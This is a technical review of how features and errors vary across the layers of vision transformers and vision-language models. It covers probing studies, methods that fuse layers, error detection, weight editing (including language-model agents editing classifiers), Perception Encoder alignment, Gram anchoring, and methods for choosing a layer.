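Here $a_{12}$ is the accuracy of the last-layer probe in per cent. The oracle accuracy $a_{\text{oracle}}$ is the share of images that at least one of the 12 probes classifies correctly. The rate ranged from 18% to 76%. For comparison, the last column gives the rate expected from 11 independent random guesses, $1-(1-1/C)^{11}$ for $C$ classes.

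| Dataset | Classes | Errors at the last layer | Wrong at every layer | Recovery rate (%) | Random guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10,971 | 9,007 | 18 | 1 |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 913 | 555 | 39 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 3,519 | 2,018 | 43 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 132 | 43 | 67 | 69 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 268 | 64 | 76 | 69 |
| Tissue samples | 2 | 4,202 | 1,286 | 69 | over 99 |

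The highest rates come from tasks with two classes, where any probe that disagrees with a wrong answer is automatically right. The rates of 18% on ImageNet and 39% on aircraft are better evidence that earlier layers contain useful information.

Di Salvo and colleagues also asked whether the corrections come from a few layers or many. Let $c_\ell$ be the probability that layer $\ell$ is right when the last layer is wrong. That layer's share of the corrections is $s_\ell = c_\ell/(c_1+\dots+c_{11})$, and the correction entropy is

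$$H = \sum_{\ell=1}^{11} s_\ell\,\log\frac{1}{s_\ell}$$

If there were only two earlier layers and each corrected 20% of the errors, the entropy would be 0.69. If one corrected 38% and the other 2%, it would be 0.20. On ImageNet, layer 11 corrects 1,356 errors and layer 1 corrects seven. On the tissue samples, every layer corrects between 1,070 and 1,794.

Across the 16 datasets, correction entropy and recovery rate correlate at 0.87. Recovery is also higher on datasets where the layers' scores are more alike on images that both layers get wrong (recovery and disagreement correlate at −0.77). The researchers conclude that the layers act as slightly different readings of one shared signal rather than as a varied group of experts.

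The number of classes could explain much of both correlations. When there are few classes, even weak early probes are often right by chance, which raises the recovery rate and spreads the corrections evenly over depth. On a two-class task, two probes that are both wrong must have chosen the same class, so their scores will tend to be similar. Comparing tasks with the same number of classes would test the explanation better.

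### Nobody knows which layer to trust

The oracle picks a layer using the true label, which is unknown for a new image. On ImageNet, the layer 11 probe corrects 1,356 of the last layer's errors but is wrong on 10,667 images that the last layer gets right. Switching to layer 11 for every image would therefore introduce almost eight errors for each one it corrected.

Simple ways of combining the 12 probes recover little. Averaged over the 16 datasets, choosing the best single layer for each dataset, rather than for each image, gives 89.5%, and the oracle reaches 93.7%. Averaging the probes' probabilities gives 88.4%, a majority vote gives 65.3%, and a learned weighting of their scores gives 89.7%.

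Di Salvo and colleagues combine the features instead of the answers. Their method, VFusion, joins the 12 CLS tokens into one vector of 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers. A trained network compresses this to 256 numbers, from which a small classifier predicts the label. The ViT stays frozen. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}R_{ij}^2$$

where $d = 256$ and $R_{ij}$ is the correlation between two of the compressed numbers over a batch of images. The second term discourages them from repeating the same information.

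VFusion reaches 91.4%, which closes 45% of the gap between the best layer and the oracle, but its classifier is much larger than the single-layer probes. The same network reached 90.7% when the researchers gave it only the last layer's CLS token. Earlier layers therefore account for 0.7 of the 1.9 points gained, and the larger classifier accounts for the other 1.2.

Earlier layers help more on some datasets than on others. Compared with the same network using only the last layer, VFusion raises accuracy from 75.0% to 79.3% on traffic signs and from 75.4% to 79.6% on aircraft, but only from 81.7% to 82.0% on ImageNet. On the nine harder datasets, using only the later half of the layers lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, so most of the useful information is in the later layers.

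VFusion averages 84.6% on five datasets with altered images or misleading backgrounds, compared with 83.8% for the best layer and 89.2% for the oracle. The comparison with an equally large last-layer classifier covers only the 16 ordinary datasets, so it is unclear whether this smaller gain comes from combining layers or from the size of the classifier.

### Predicting when the final label is wrong

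A system that can't correct an error may still be able to flag it for a person to check. *LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026) predicts errors from the class scores in the last $L$ layers of a ViT-Large. It trains a linear classifier on the CLS token of each layer. It then records the score of the model's final predicted class and the scores of that class's $K$ strongest competitors, in each of the last $L$ layers and in the model's own output.

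They add seven measures of how the leading classes change, including the share of steps at which the top class switches and how late the final answer becomes the top class and stays there. Suppose the top classes in four layers and the final output are fox, cat, cat, dog, dog. The top class switches in two of the four steps, a rate of 0.5. "Dog" becomes the top class and stays there from the fourth of the five positions, so the commitment depth is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. A linear classifier then uses all these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is wrong.

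The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which rises when a detector finds more errors with fewer false alarms. A random detector's score is about equal to the model's error rate. The six baselines shown are the strongest of the eight that Beigelman and Freiman tested on ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random detector | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
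| Highest final score | 0.540 | 0.368 | 0.697 |
| Entropy of the final probabilities | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Gap between the two highest final scores | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Linear probe on an inner layer | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on activations from all layers | 0.539 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| Classifier trained on the highest final scores | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

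The earlier layers improve detection on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not on Places365, a collection of scenes. The improvement comes from the layers' class scores. Adding the seven measures of change lowered the result by 0.011 on average when the detector was trained and tested on the same dataset, but raised it by 0.016 when the detector was tested on a different one. Unstable leading classes may therefore be a warning sign that transfers better between datasets, but a weak one. The detector also doesn't identify the correct label.

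### Editing the weights

Another way to repair a known error is to change the model itself. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, corrected a ViT-B/16 using a single misclassified image and its true label. They judged each edit by three tests:

- Reliability means that the edited model gets this image right.
- Generalisation means that it also corrects similar errors, such as other volleyballs it took for basketballs.
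- Locality means that its answers to unrelated images stay the same.

To narrow the search, they fine-tuned either the attention parts or the MLPs of three neighbouring layers at a time, on 100 of these volleyball errors. Fine-tuning the MLPs of layers 8 to 10, counting from 1, gave the best balance between generalisation and locality. Fine-tuning attention changed too many unrelated answers.

A second network then chooses which weights in these MLPs to change for a given image. It produces a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, and the edit is

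$$\phi' = \phi + m\odot\Delta\phi$$

where $\phi$ are the old weights and $\Delta\phi$ is the change from fine-tuning. Real errors are scarce, so the researchers trained the mask network on artificial ones. They pasted a piece of one photograph onto another and rewarded masks that let a few training steps restore the original prediction while changing few weights.

Their benchmark has 16 groups of natural photographs, with 2,354 images in all, and two groups of AI-generated ones. They edited the model on one image and measured generalisation on the rest of its group. They measured locality on 2,071 images for which the model's predictions were uncertain, since these predictions are the easiest to disturb. Most editing methods corrected the chosen image almost every time, but none combined high generalisation with high locality, and the learned masks gave the best trade-off between the two.

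Random masks of the same size did clearly worse only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the model's weights, so the choice of weights matters mainly for very small edits. Layers 8 to 10 are where an edit works best, but the error may begin elsewhere. Yang and colleagues cite work on language models in which locating a fact was a poor guide to where to edit it. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that no single layer of a convolutional network was always the best one to edit.

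### Whole classes and automated editors

Later methods change how a model handles a whole class rather than a single image. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, subtract a class's average final-layer vector before fine-tuning from its average after fine-tuning. Adding or subtracting this difference changes how the model treats the class. In a test on satellite images, they made a classifier forget one class completely, while accuracy on the others fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%. Making a model forget a class is easier than correcting its mistakes, though, because the model can give any wrong label for that class's images.

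In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Ropinski and Kranz let language models edit classifiers directly. The language model can read weights, make up to eight edits and check their effect on a few labelled examples, but it receives no images and can't use gradients. Its score is the share of targeted errors it corrects on new images, minus the share of other correct answers it breaks.

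On an ordinary ViT-B/16, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 at fixing a confusion between two groups of CIFAR-100 classes. For misclassified sketches, the scores were 0.82 and 0.81. In 587 of 600 runs across all networks and tasks, the language models changed the weights of the final layer. A typical edit has the form

$$W' = W + \beta\,(e_t - e_y)\,d^{\mathsf T}$$

which adds $\beta d$ to the vector of the right class $t$ and subtracts it from that of the wrong class $y$. The direction $d$ separates the misclassified examples from images whose labels should stay the same. In the invented cat example, such an edit would move the cat and fox vectors and leave the CLS token alone. It can work without anyone knowing where the error began, as long as the final features still distinguish the affected images.

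The edits lowered accuracy on the full test sets by 3 to 4 points. Ropinski and Kranz also simulated such changes during training to make classifiers easier to edit. On the ViT, this raised the scores for the confusion task to 0.75 and 0.74, but didn't help with sketches. For Astra, training with softer labels alone had already reached 0.74.

Finding the cause matters more when the fault lies deeper. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults such as reordered weights or swapped layers in vision models and had Claude Opus 5.5 look for them. Across all the models, 115 of the 124 runs with a correct diagnosis led to a repair, compared with none of the 13 runs with a wrong diagnosis.

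In one test on ViT-B/16, the agent wasn't told whether a fault existed. It repaired four of 12 faulty models and declared another four healthy. When it also received typical activation statistics for each part of the healthy model, it repaired eight and overlooked none. A ResNet-50 stores similar statistics in its normalisation layers, but a ViT doesn't. The faults in this test could be reversed exactly, and a healthy model was available for comparison, but a ViT that mistakes a volleyball for a basketball may never have had a correct version to restore.

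## When the best features are not in the last layer

An inner layer can suit a whole task better than the last layer, just as an earlier layer can hold the right label for a misclassified image. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of a large ViT from Meta and found that its best features for many tasks were well before the last layer. They then retrained the model so that its last layer would provide those features.

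The starting model, PE core, is trained the same way as CLIP. Its largest version has 1.9 billion parameters and 50 layers, numbered from 1. It trained on 5.4 billion image-caption pairs, many of them repeatedly, at resolutions that rose from 98 to 448 pixels. A short second phase used 22 million captioned videos and averaged the vectors of eight frames from each. The largest version has no CLS token. Instead, a small attention block after layer 50 pools the patch tokens into one vector, and training compares only that vector with the caption.

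### Testing every layer

Bolya and colleagues froze PE core and trained the same kind of decoder on one layer after another. They did the same with DINOv2 and with AIMv2, a ViT trained to generate captions. Tracking needed no decoder, because it follows an object through a video by matching patch tokens. The table gives the best layer's score, with the layer in brackets, followed by the last layer's score:

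| Model (number of layers) | Tracking | Segmentation (%) | Depth error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Large (24) | 39.4 (17), 37.1 | 39.4 (19), 38.3 | 0.366 (19), 0.397 |
| AIMv2-3B (24) | 54.7 (13), 29.3 | 41.6 (20), 31.9 | 0.311 (16), 0.326 |
| DINOv2 giant (40) | 58.5 (40), 58.5 | 48.7 (37), 48.4 | 0.279 (27), 0.290 |
| PE core (50) | 56.8 (32), 42.8 | 41.5 (44), 38.6 | 0.249 (39), 0.309 |

PE core's last layer scored 14 points below its best layer on tracking and about 3 points below its best layer on segmentation. The best layer for object detection was around layer 40. When the encoder was connected to a language model, layer 47 was best for answering questions about images, and the last layer was very poor at locating objects from a description.

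Performance declined less by the last layer on tasks closer to a model's training objective. PE core stayed strong at classification, and DINOv2 kept its spatial features through the last layer. But DINOv2's later layers were worse for answering questions about images, and it is trained without captions, so the decline isn't specific to training with captions.

The size of the loss also depends on the decoder. The depth errors in the table were measured with a fairly large trained decoder. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, used only a linear decoder on PE core's last layer and measured an error of 0.590 metres, almost twice the error in the table. A larger decoder can apparently recover some of the detail that the last layer no longer holds in a simple form.

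### Why the last layers lose detail

Bolya and colleagues argue that the last layers of PE core work as a "decoder" that turns general features into the global summary needed for matching captions. Part of their evidence comes from a smaller 24-layer model, which they improved in eight steps while keeping the dataset and computation fixed. Over these steps, the best layer's score for object detection rose by almost 10 points, but the last layer's score stopped improving after the first step, which gradually increased the resolution. Larger batches and a different optimiser, which mainly help the model match captions, did not improve the best layer. In the final version, the best layer was six layers before the end.

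Increasing model size had a similar effect. With the improved recipe, the best layer kept improving up to the size of PE core, although the largest model followed a different training schedule. The best layer levelled off at about 300 million parameters with the original CLIP recipe. The last layer stagnated under both recipes, so testing only the output would have missed the benefit of a larger model.

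Attention maps suggest why tracking peaks at layer 32. Up to that layer, patches mainly attend to their surroundings. From layer 33 on, every patch also attends to a few background patches, which the researchers call global tokens and compare with the high-norm tokens in other ViTs. Tracking requires precise local features to match patches from frame to frame, so it is the first task to get worse.

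However, global tokens can't fully explain the later decline, because depth estimation, detection and segmentation all peak between about layers 39 and 44, well after these tokens appear. The maps also show only that the change in attention coincides with the drop in tracking. Removing the tokens, or training the model with registers, would better test whether the tokens cause the drop.

### Aligning the output with a language model

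The first repair, language alignment, trains the encoder together with the language model Llama 3.2 3B. A small MLP, the projector, converts patch tokens into inputs for the language model. The researchers first train only the projector, on a million image-text pairs, and then train all the parts on 70 million examples, including photographs, documents, charts and videos. The training target is the next token of the text. Afterwards they keep the encoder, now called PE lang, and discard the language model.

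Shorter trials with 20 million examples connected the projector to three different layers of PE core. Captioning scores can exceed 100.

| Layer connected | Documents and charts | Captioning | Other image questions | Video questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 | 76.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 | 75.9 |

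The advantage of layer 47 over layer 50 comes almost entirely from documents and charts, and captioning was slightly better with features from the last layer. PE lang therefore starts from layer 47 and drops the last three layers. In the finished encoder, the last layer was the best for every type of language task.

The choice of layer made a difference of 2.2 points on average. Other changes brought similar gains: 1.6 points from using a language model with 3 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, 1.8 from regularising the encoder, and 2.1 from using all 70 million examples. Much of PE lang's final performance therefore comes from scale and further training.

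The comparison with PE core supports the same conclusion. Bolya and colleagues connected each frozen encoder to a new language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and took PE core's features from its best inner layer. PE lang still scored higher than PE core on documents and charts (72.4 versus 60.8) and on other image questions (78.1 versus 73.3). With Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model from a different family, PE lang scored 72.9 on documents and charts, and PE core scored 64.8. No tested layer of PE core matched PE lang's scores, and the alignment data included many documents and charts.

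Locating described objects is a better test of whether alignment brings out existing features, because the alignment data contained no examples of this task. With Llama, alignment raised the score from 66.6 to 71.3. But PE core's layer was chosen by its average on the other tasks, so a different layer might have narrowed the gap.

### Aligning the output for spatial tasks

Spatial tasks use many different decoders, so Bolya and colleagues trained the second version, PE spatial, to imitate two frozen teachers. One is layer 41 of PE core itself. If $s_i$ is the new model's last-layer token for patch $i$ and $t_i$ the teacher's token, the first loss is

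$$L_{\text{core}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(s_i,t_i)$$

(The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but without it training would push the two tokens apart.) The researchers also hide 75% of the patches from the new model, which makes the target harder to copy.

The other teacher is SAM 2.1, a model that outlines the object at a given point. SAM's own features contain global tokens too, so the researchers use its outlines instead. They query it at 1,024 points on a 32 by 32 grid, and each query returns a map of scores over the image. Reading all the maps at patch $i$ gives a vector $m_i$ of 1,024 numbers, which is similar for patches on the same object. The second loss is, apart from a rescaling of the teacher's similarities,

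$$L_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(\cos(s_i,s_j)-\cos(m_i,m_j)\big)^2$$

This loss constrains which patches resemble each other but not what their vectors contain.

With layer 41 as the only teacher, the last layer did well at detection, segmentation and depth but fell short on tracking. With SAM alone, tracking improved greatly, but the other tasks got worse because SAM's outlines carry little information about what the objects are. Using both teachers gave the best overall result, although tracking was worse than with SAM alone. The researchers considered layer 32 of PE core as a teacher for local detail but chose SAM, so they don't show whether the model's own features would have been enough.

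Comparing PE spatial with the best layers of PE core separates the two sources of improvement. All figures are changes from PE core's last layer:

| Task | Reading PE core's best layer | Using PE spatial's last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking (points) | +14.0 | +18.7 |
| Segmentation (points) | +2.9 | +10.3 |
| Depth error (m) | −0.060 | −0.034 |

Most of the tracking gain was already available at layer 32. Most of the segmentation gain wasn't available in any single layer, so the new training must have added or reorganised information. For depth, layer 39 of PE core is better than the retrained output. The researchers describe their depth results as noisy, but alignment evidently did not fully preserve every feature in the output.

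The gains are unlikely to come from extra images, since the alignment used about 300 million examples from the original dataset, compared with 86 billion in pretraining. They more likely come from SAM, whose training on outlined objects gives PE spatial a kind of supervision that PE core never had. Alignment matters most when the encoder stays frozen, since PE spatial's advantage on COCO was only 0.8 points (57.8 against 57.0) when the whole encoder was fine-tuned for detection.

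Siméoni and colleagues confirmed the improvement in an outside test. With a linear decoder on the last layer, PE core scored 38.9% on segmentation and PE spatial scored 49.3%. On matching points between different views of an object, PE spatial scored 53.8%, above PE core's 39.9% but still below DINOv2's 60.1%.

### Patch features that get worse during training

Patch features can get worse during training as well as from layer to layer in a finished model. Siméoni and colleagues saw this in the last layer of DINOv3. Their largest model has 40 layers and almost 7 billion parameters. Its ImageNet accuracy kept rising over a million training steps, but its segmentation performance began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. They saw a weaker decline in a DINOv2-size model.

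At 200,000 steps, a patch mainly resembled nearby patches and others that belonged with it. Later it also resembled many unrelated patches. High-norm tokens weren't responsible, because the model had registers and the norms of its patch tokens stayed stable. The patch tokens did become more similar to the CLS token, which suggests that global information was displacing local detail.

The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier checkpoint of the same model as a teacher. If the rows of $X_S$ are the current model's patch tokens, scaled to length 1, and those of $X_G$ are the teacher's, the extra loss is

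$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \big\lVert X_SX_S^{\mathsf T} - X_GX_G^{\mathsf T}\big\rVert_F^2$$

As in PE spatial, the loss compares tables of similarities between patches. Rotating all the current tokens together would not change the loss, so the features can keep developing as long as these similarities stay the same.

The researchers added the loss only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. In some versions, the teacher processed images at double resolution, and the researchers averaged its features down to the usual grid.

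| Teacher checkpoint | Teacher resolution | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation (%) | Depth error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 200,000 steps | Normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| 200,000 steps | Double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| 100,000 steps | Double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

A teacher taken after a million training steps gave worse results, as expected if its patch relations had already deteriorated. But the higher resolution accounted for 2.1 of the 5.4 points gained in segmentation, so the earlier checkpoint doesn't explain the whole improvement.

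In DINOv3, classification and segmentation improve steadily up to the last layer. Depth estimation, tracking and matching between views peak around layer 32, but the last layer is only slightly worse. These results are for the finished model. Testing every layer of the model just before Gram anchoring would show whether its inner layers had kept the local detail that its output had lost.

Later papers have used or tested the method. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for tissue images, also takes a checkpoint from 200,000 steps as its anchor. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the model and the teacher. With a DINO checkpoint as the teacher, anchoring a ViT-B substantially improved matching between views, whereas anchoring a ViT-L mainly made patch appearance easier to decode from deep layers. Preserving the relations between patches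 within one image doesn't guarantee that all local information survives.

### Choosing a layer without training

Many VLMs take image features from the second-to-last layer of their vision encoder, whatever the task. *Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this default on seven tasks in each of two VLMs, LLaVA-Video (with a 27-layer SigLIP encoder) and Video-LLaVA (with a 24-layer CLIP encoder). Another layer was better in 13 of the 14 cases, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. For LLaVA-Video, that layer was the last one in five of the seven tasks.

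Testing every layer is expensive, so Liu and colleagues look for a measure that predicts the best one from about 100 unlabelled examples. At each layer, they average the patch tokens of each example into one vector, subtract the mean over all examples and scale the vectors to length 1. They then calculate the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the table of similarities between examples, scaled to sum to 1. Visual dataset entropy (VDE) is

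$$\mathrm{VDE} = -\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\log\lambda_j}{\log\min(N,d)}$$

for $N$ examples and vectors of length $d$. If 100 examples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in others, the entropy is log 10 / log 100 = 0.5. If they vary in only one direction, it is 0. The idea is that a layer which spreads the examples over many directions makes them easier to tell apart.

The next table shows how often the best layer was among the three with the highest entropy. The last column gives the result of a simpler rule that always picks the final three layers, calculated from the best layers Liu and colleagues report.

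| Model | Entropy before the projector | Entropy after the projector | Final three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video (SigLIP) | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Video-LLaVA (CLIP) | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Before the projector, entropy finds the best layer in nine of 14 cases, no more than the simple rule does. It has an advantage in the SigLIP model, where its first choice was right every time, including on two video tasks whose best layers were 25 and 23. Relying on its first choice would be risky in the CLIP model, where that layer gave 26.5% accuracy on a task about where a person is looking, compared with 36.4% for the default layer.

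The projector changes how the layers rank by entropy. On a test of depth and distance with SigLIP, layer 27 had the highest entropy before the projector and the highest accuracy, 83.2%. After the projector, layer 19 had the highest entropy, but using it gave only 75.9% accuracy. The later layers still tended to have high entropy after projection. Liu and colleagues also compared the layout of the image vectors with that of the question vectors, but after the projector this measure varied little between layers and couldn't identify the best one.

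All these tests kept the projector and language model fixed, although both had been trained on features from the default layer. The results therefore show which layer works best in an existing VLM. Training a new projector for each layer, as Bolya and colleagues did, might lead to a different best layer and a larger gain.

### Another layer, several layers or retraining

Reading from another layer is the easiest repair. It can also save computation, since a system that tracks objects with layer 32 of PE core can skip the remaining 18 layers. But each task needs its own test to find the best layer, and the features may need rescaling. Siméoni and colleagues found a few dimensions with very large values throughout DINOv3. The model's final normalisation shrinks these values at the output, but applying it to earlier layers sometimes reduced performance, so the researchers recommend fitting a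 new normalisation for those layers.

The best features may also come from inside a layer rather than from its output. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) distinguishes eight points within each layer of a ViT, such as the output of the attention part and the hidden activations of the MLP. A larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. Choosing both the layer and the point within it gave much larger gains than choosing only the layer. For vision models, always using the MLP's hidden activations in the last layer achieved 42% of the possible gain on average. The last layer may therefore contain useful features even when its output gives poor results.

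Retraining gives users one output to read, but they still have to choose between PE lang and PE spatial for their task because the two are separate encoders. Retraining also needs a suitable teacher or a large set of examples, but the resulting encoder can outperform every layer of the original model, as it did for segmentation.

Combining several layers avoids having to pick one and leaves the encoder unchanged, but gives the decoder a larger input. For classification with DINOv2, VFusion gained little from adding earlier layers. The benefit could be greater for PE core, whose best layers for tracking and segmentation are 12 layers apart. Bolya and colleagues used one layer at a time in their segmentation and depth tests, so it is unknown how much of PE spatial's 10-point segmentation gain a decoder could get by using several PE core layers together.

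## Vision-language models: is the error in the vision encoder or after it?

A vision-language model (VLM) can misread a chart or miscount an animal's legs even if its vision encoder represents them correctly. Most of these models have three parts: the vision encoder, the projector (a linear map or small MLP that converts patch tokens into inputs for the language model) and the language model, which writes the answer. To locate an error, researchers compare what they can read at each point with what the model answers:

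| Part at fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | No suitable probe can read the detail from the encoder's output |
| Projector | A probe can read the detail before the projector but not after it |
| Language model | A probe can read the detail from the projected vectors, but the answer is wrong |

The image reaches the language model only through the encoder and the projector. If a probe can read an image detail inside the language model, and the question doesn't reveal that detail, then the encoder and projector must both have preserved it. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the detail was lost.

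Measuring at only two points also limits how precisely a study can locate the error. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), for example, compares a probe on the encoder's output with the model's final text. A difference between them shows that information is lost after the encoder, but not whether it is lost in the projector or the language model.

### Reading points from a chart

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLMs on 768 simple scatter plots. Each plot has 1 to 16 points, and each point has its own combination of colour and shape. The questions ask for the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the highest or lowest point, and the mean. All three models always counted a single point correctly and never counted 16 correctly.

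For each of the 16 possible objects, such as the red square, the researchers trained linear probes to read its coordinates at every layer. They tested the probes on combinations of coordinates that were missing from the training images. In the vision encoders of all three models, the probes were 100% accurate. The language models differed:

| Model | Coordinates readable in the language model | Model's own list of coordinates in crowded plots |
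|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | Increasingly, but never as well as in the encoder | About 20% correct |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Much less than in the encoder, with no recovery | About 20% correct |
| InternVL3 14B | Fairly well throughout | Almost all correct |

Giving Llama and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates improved their answers substantially, as expected if wrong coordinates cause the other errors. Asking the models to list the coordinates themselves first helped little or made the answers worse. The arithmetic in these two models is therefore mostly sound, and their main difficulty is getting the positions out of the image.

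Tartaglini and colleagues place the fault in the hand-off between vision and language. But each probe had an easier task than the language model, because it only looked for one object. The language model has to work out from the words "red square" which image vectors matter, and it may fail at this even if the projector passes on every position. The hand-off also can't explain all the errors, because InternVL3 listed the coordinates of points in crowded plots almost perfectly but never counted 16 points correctly.

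### A correct count that barely affects the answer

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of images, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Across 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct count for 138 of the normal images but only six of the edited ones, for which it usually gave the normal count.

The researchers trained small MLP probes to read the count from the last token of the prompt at every layer of the language model. They considered only layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on held-out examples. Among the edited images for which the model had given the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model.

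In those cases, the encoder and projector had evidently passed on the count. In the remaining cases, we can't tell from the result where the count was lost. The percentages are somewhat inflated because a case counts as a success if even one layer succeeds, as with the oracle that picks the best layer for a misclassified image.

To find out when the count affects the answer, Zhou and colleagues took the last token's vector from the edited image's run and copied it into the normal image's run, one layer at a time. Let $m$ be the score for the edited count minus the score for the familiar count. The effect of a swap is

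$$\Delta t = m_{\text{after swap}} - m_{\text{normal}}$$

In the 3B model, whose language model has 36 layers numbered from 0, the average effects were:

| Place of the swap | $\Delta t$ |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| After attention in layer 27 | 0.227 |
| After the MLP in layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After the last layer | 0.301 |

Most of the effect enters the last token through attention in layer 27. This doesn't mean layer 27 is the source of the error, because after an earlier swap, later layers still attend to the image tokens of the normal ostrich and can overwrite what the researchers copied. Early changes to a ViT's CLS token have little effect for a similar reason.

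A swap after the last layer reproduces the edited run's scores exactly, so 0.301 is the full average effect of adding a leg to the picture. This effect is usually too small to change the model's answer from the familiar count.

### Estimating how much goes wrong after the encoder

*Encoded but Unused* (2026) estimates that a LLaVA model had encoded the necessary evidence in 84.4% of its errors, and a Qwen model in 70.0%. It tests for this by probing the models' layers for the object in question and for the correct attribute, such as its colour or material.

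An imperfect probe can bias such a figure. Suppose a probe detects evidence in 90% of the cases where it exists and wrongly reports it in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. If the probe reports evidence for a share $q$ of all errors, the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{q-0.2}{0.9-0.2}$$

so a reported 70% would mean about 71%, but a reported 40% would mean only 29%. *Encoded but Unused* derives bounds that allow for probe errors, and its conservative lower limits are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Even by these limits, most of the errors occur after the models have encoded the evidence.

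Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports an even larger-looking separation, but it is weaker evidence. Zhang blurred the part of the image that a question asks about and measured how far the probabilities of the next word moved:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(\cdot\mid x,q)\,\big\|\,f(\cdot\mid x_{\text{blurred}},q)\big)$$

For 83 examples with a very low index in Qwen3-VL, linear probes on the encoders of six VLMs distinguished blurred from clean images with 72 to 79% accuracy. The most likely answer word changed in only 2 to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first, which gives a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 for every model.

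This subtraction exaggerates the problem. A probe that guesses is right half the time, so it would produce a gap of 0.5 with any model that never changes its answer. Zhang also selected examples where Qwen3-VL's output had hardly changed, which made changed answers unlikely.

More importantly, the probe detects blur, not the answer to the question. A model that can still recognise a blurred dog should still answer "dog". On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of the examples and on none of the most sensitive fifth. On another benchmark, MMVP, it was wrong on 15.0% of the least sensitive fifth and 25.0% of the most sensitive fifth. Insensitivity to blur can therefore accompany errors, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

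### When a probe reads a habit instead of the image

Probes inside the language model face a further problem, because the question may already suggest the answer. If lamps usually hang above tables, a probe could predict "above" from the words alone. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) tests for this by replacing the image with a plain grey one and asking the same question again:

| Relation | Accuracy with the image | Effect of the grey image |
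|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82% | Falls to 49% |
| Above or below | 59% | Almost none |
| Nearer or farther | Below chance | Rises |

Linear probes read all three relations well and were most accurate on above/below, at 94%. But this was the only relation for which the model didn't use the image, and the probe had picked up a tendency to answer "above".

Adjusting the activations along the vertical direction raised accuracy on this relation from 59% to 79% without any training. The paper attributes this gain, too, to the model's default answer, although it looks like the recovery of hidden visual knowledge.

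Probes on the vision encoder avoid this problem because the encoder in these models never receives the question. The edited ostrich images also guard against it, since the correct count differs from the one the question suggests. But a probe learns to extract a property from labelled examples, and the language model may never have learned to extract it.

### Evidence against the encoder

The clearest apparent example of a fault in an encoder comes from tests on diagrams. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on graphs of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. The model named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time but its direction only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did little better at deciding whether a path connected two nodes.

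The researchers trained linear probes on single patch tokens. The probes' accuracy rose with encoder depth for properties of the nodes but stayed close to chance for properties of the arrows. Scores slightly above chance may be due to luck, because the researchers report the best patch position for each layout. With 200 images and two possible answers, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of many positions will usually beat 50%.

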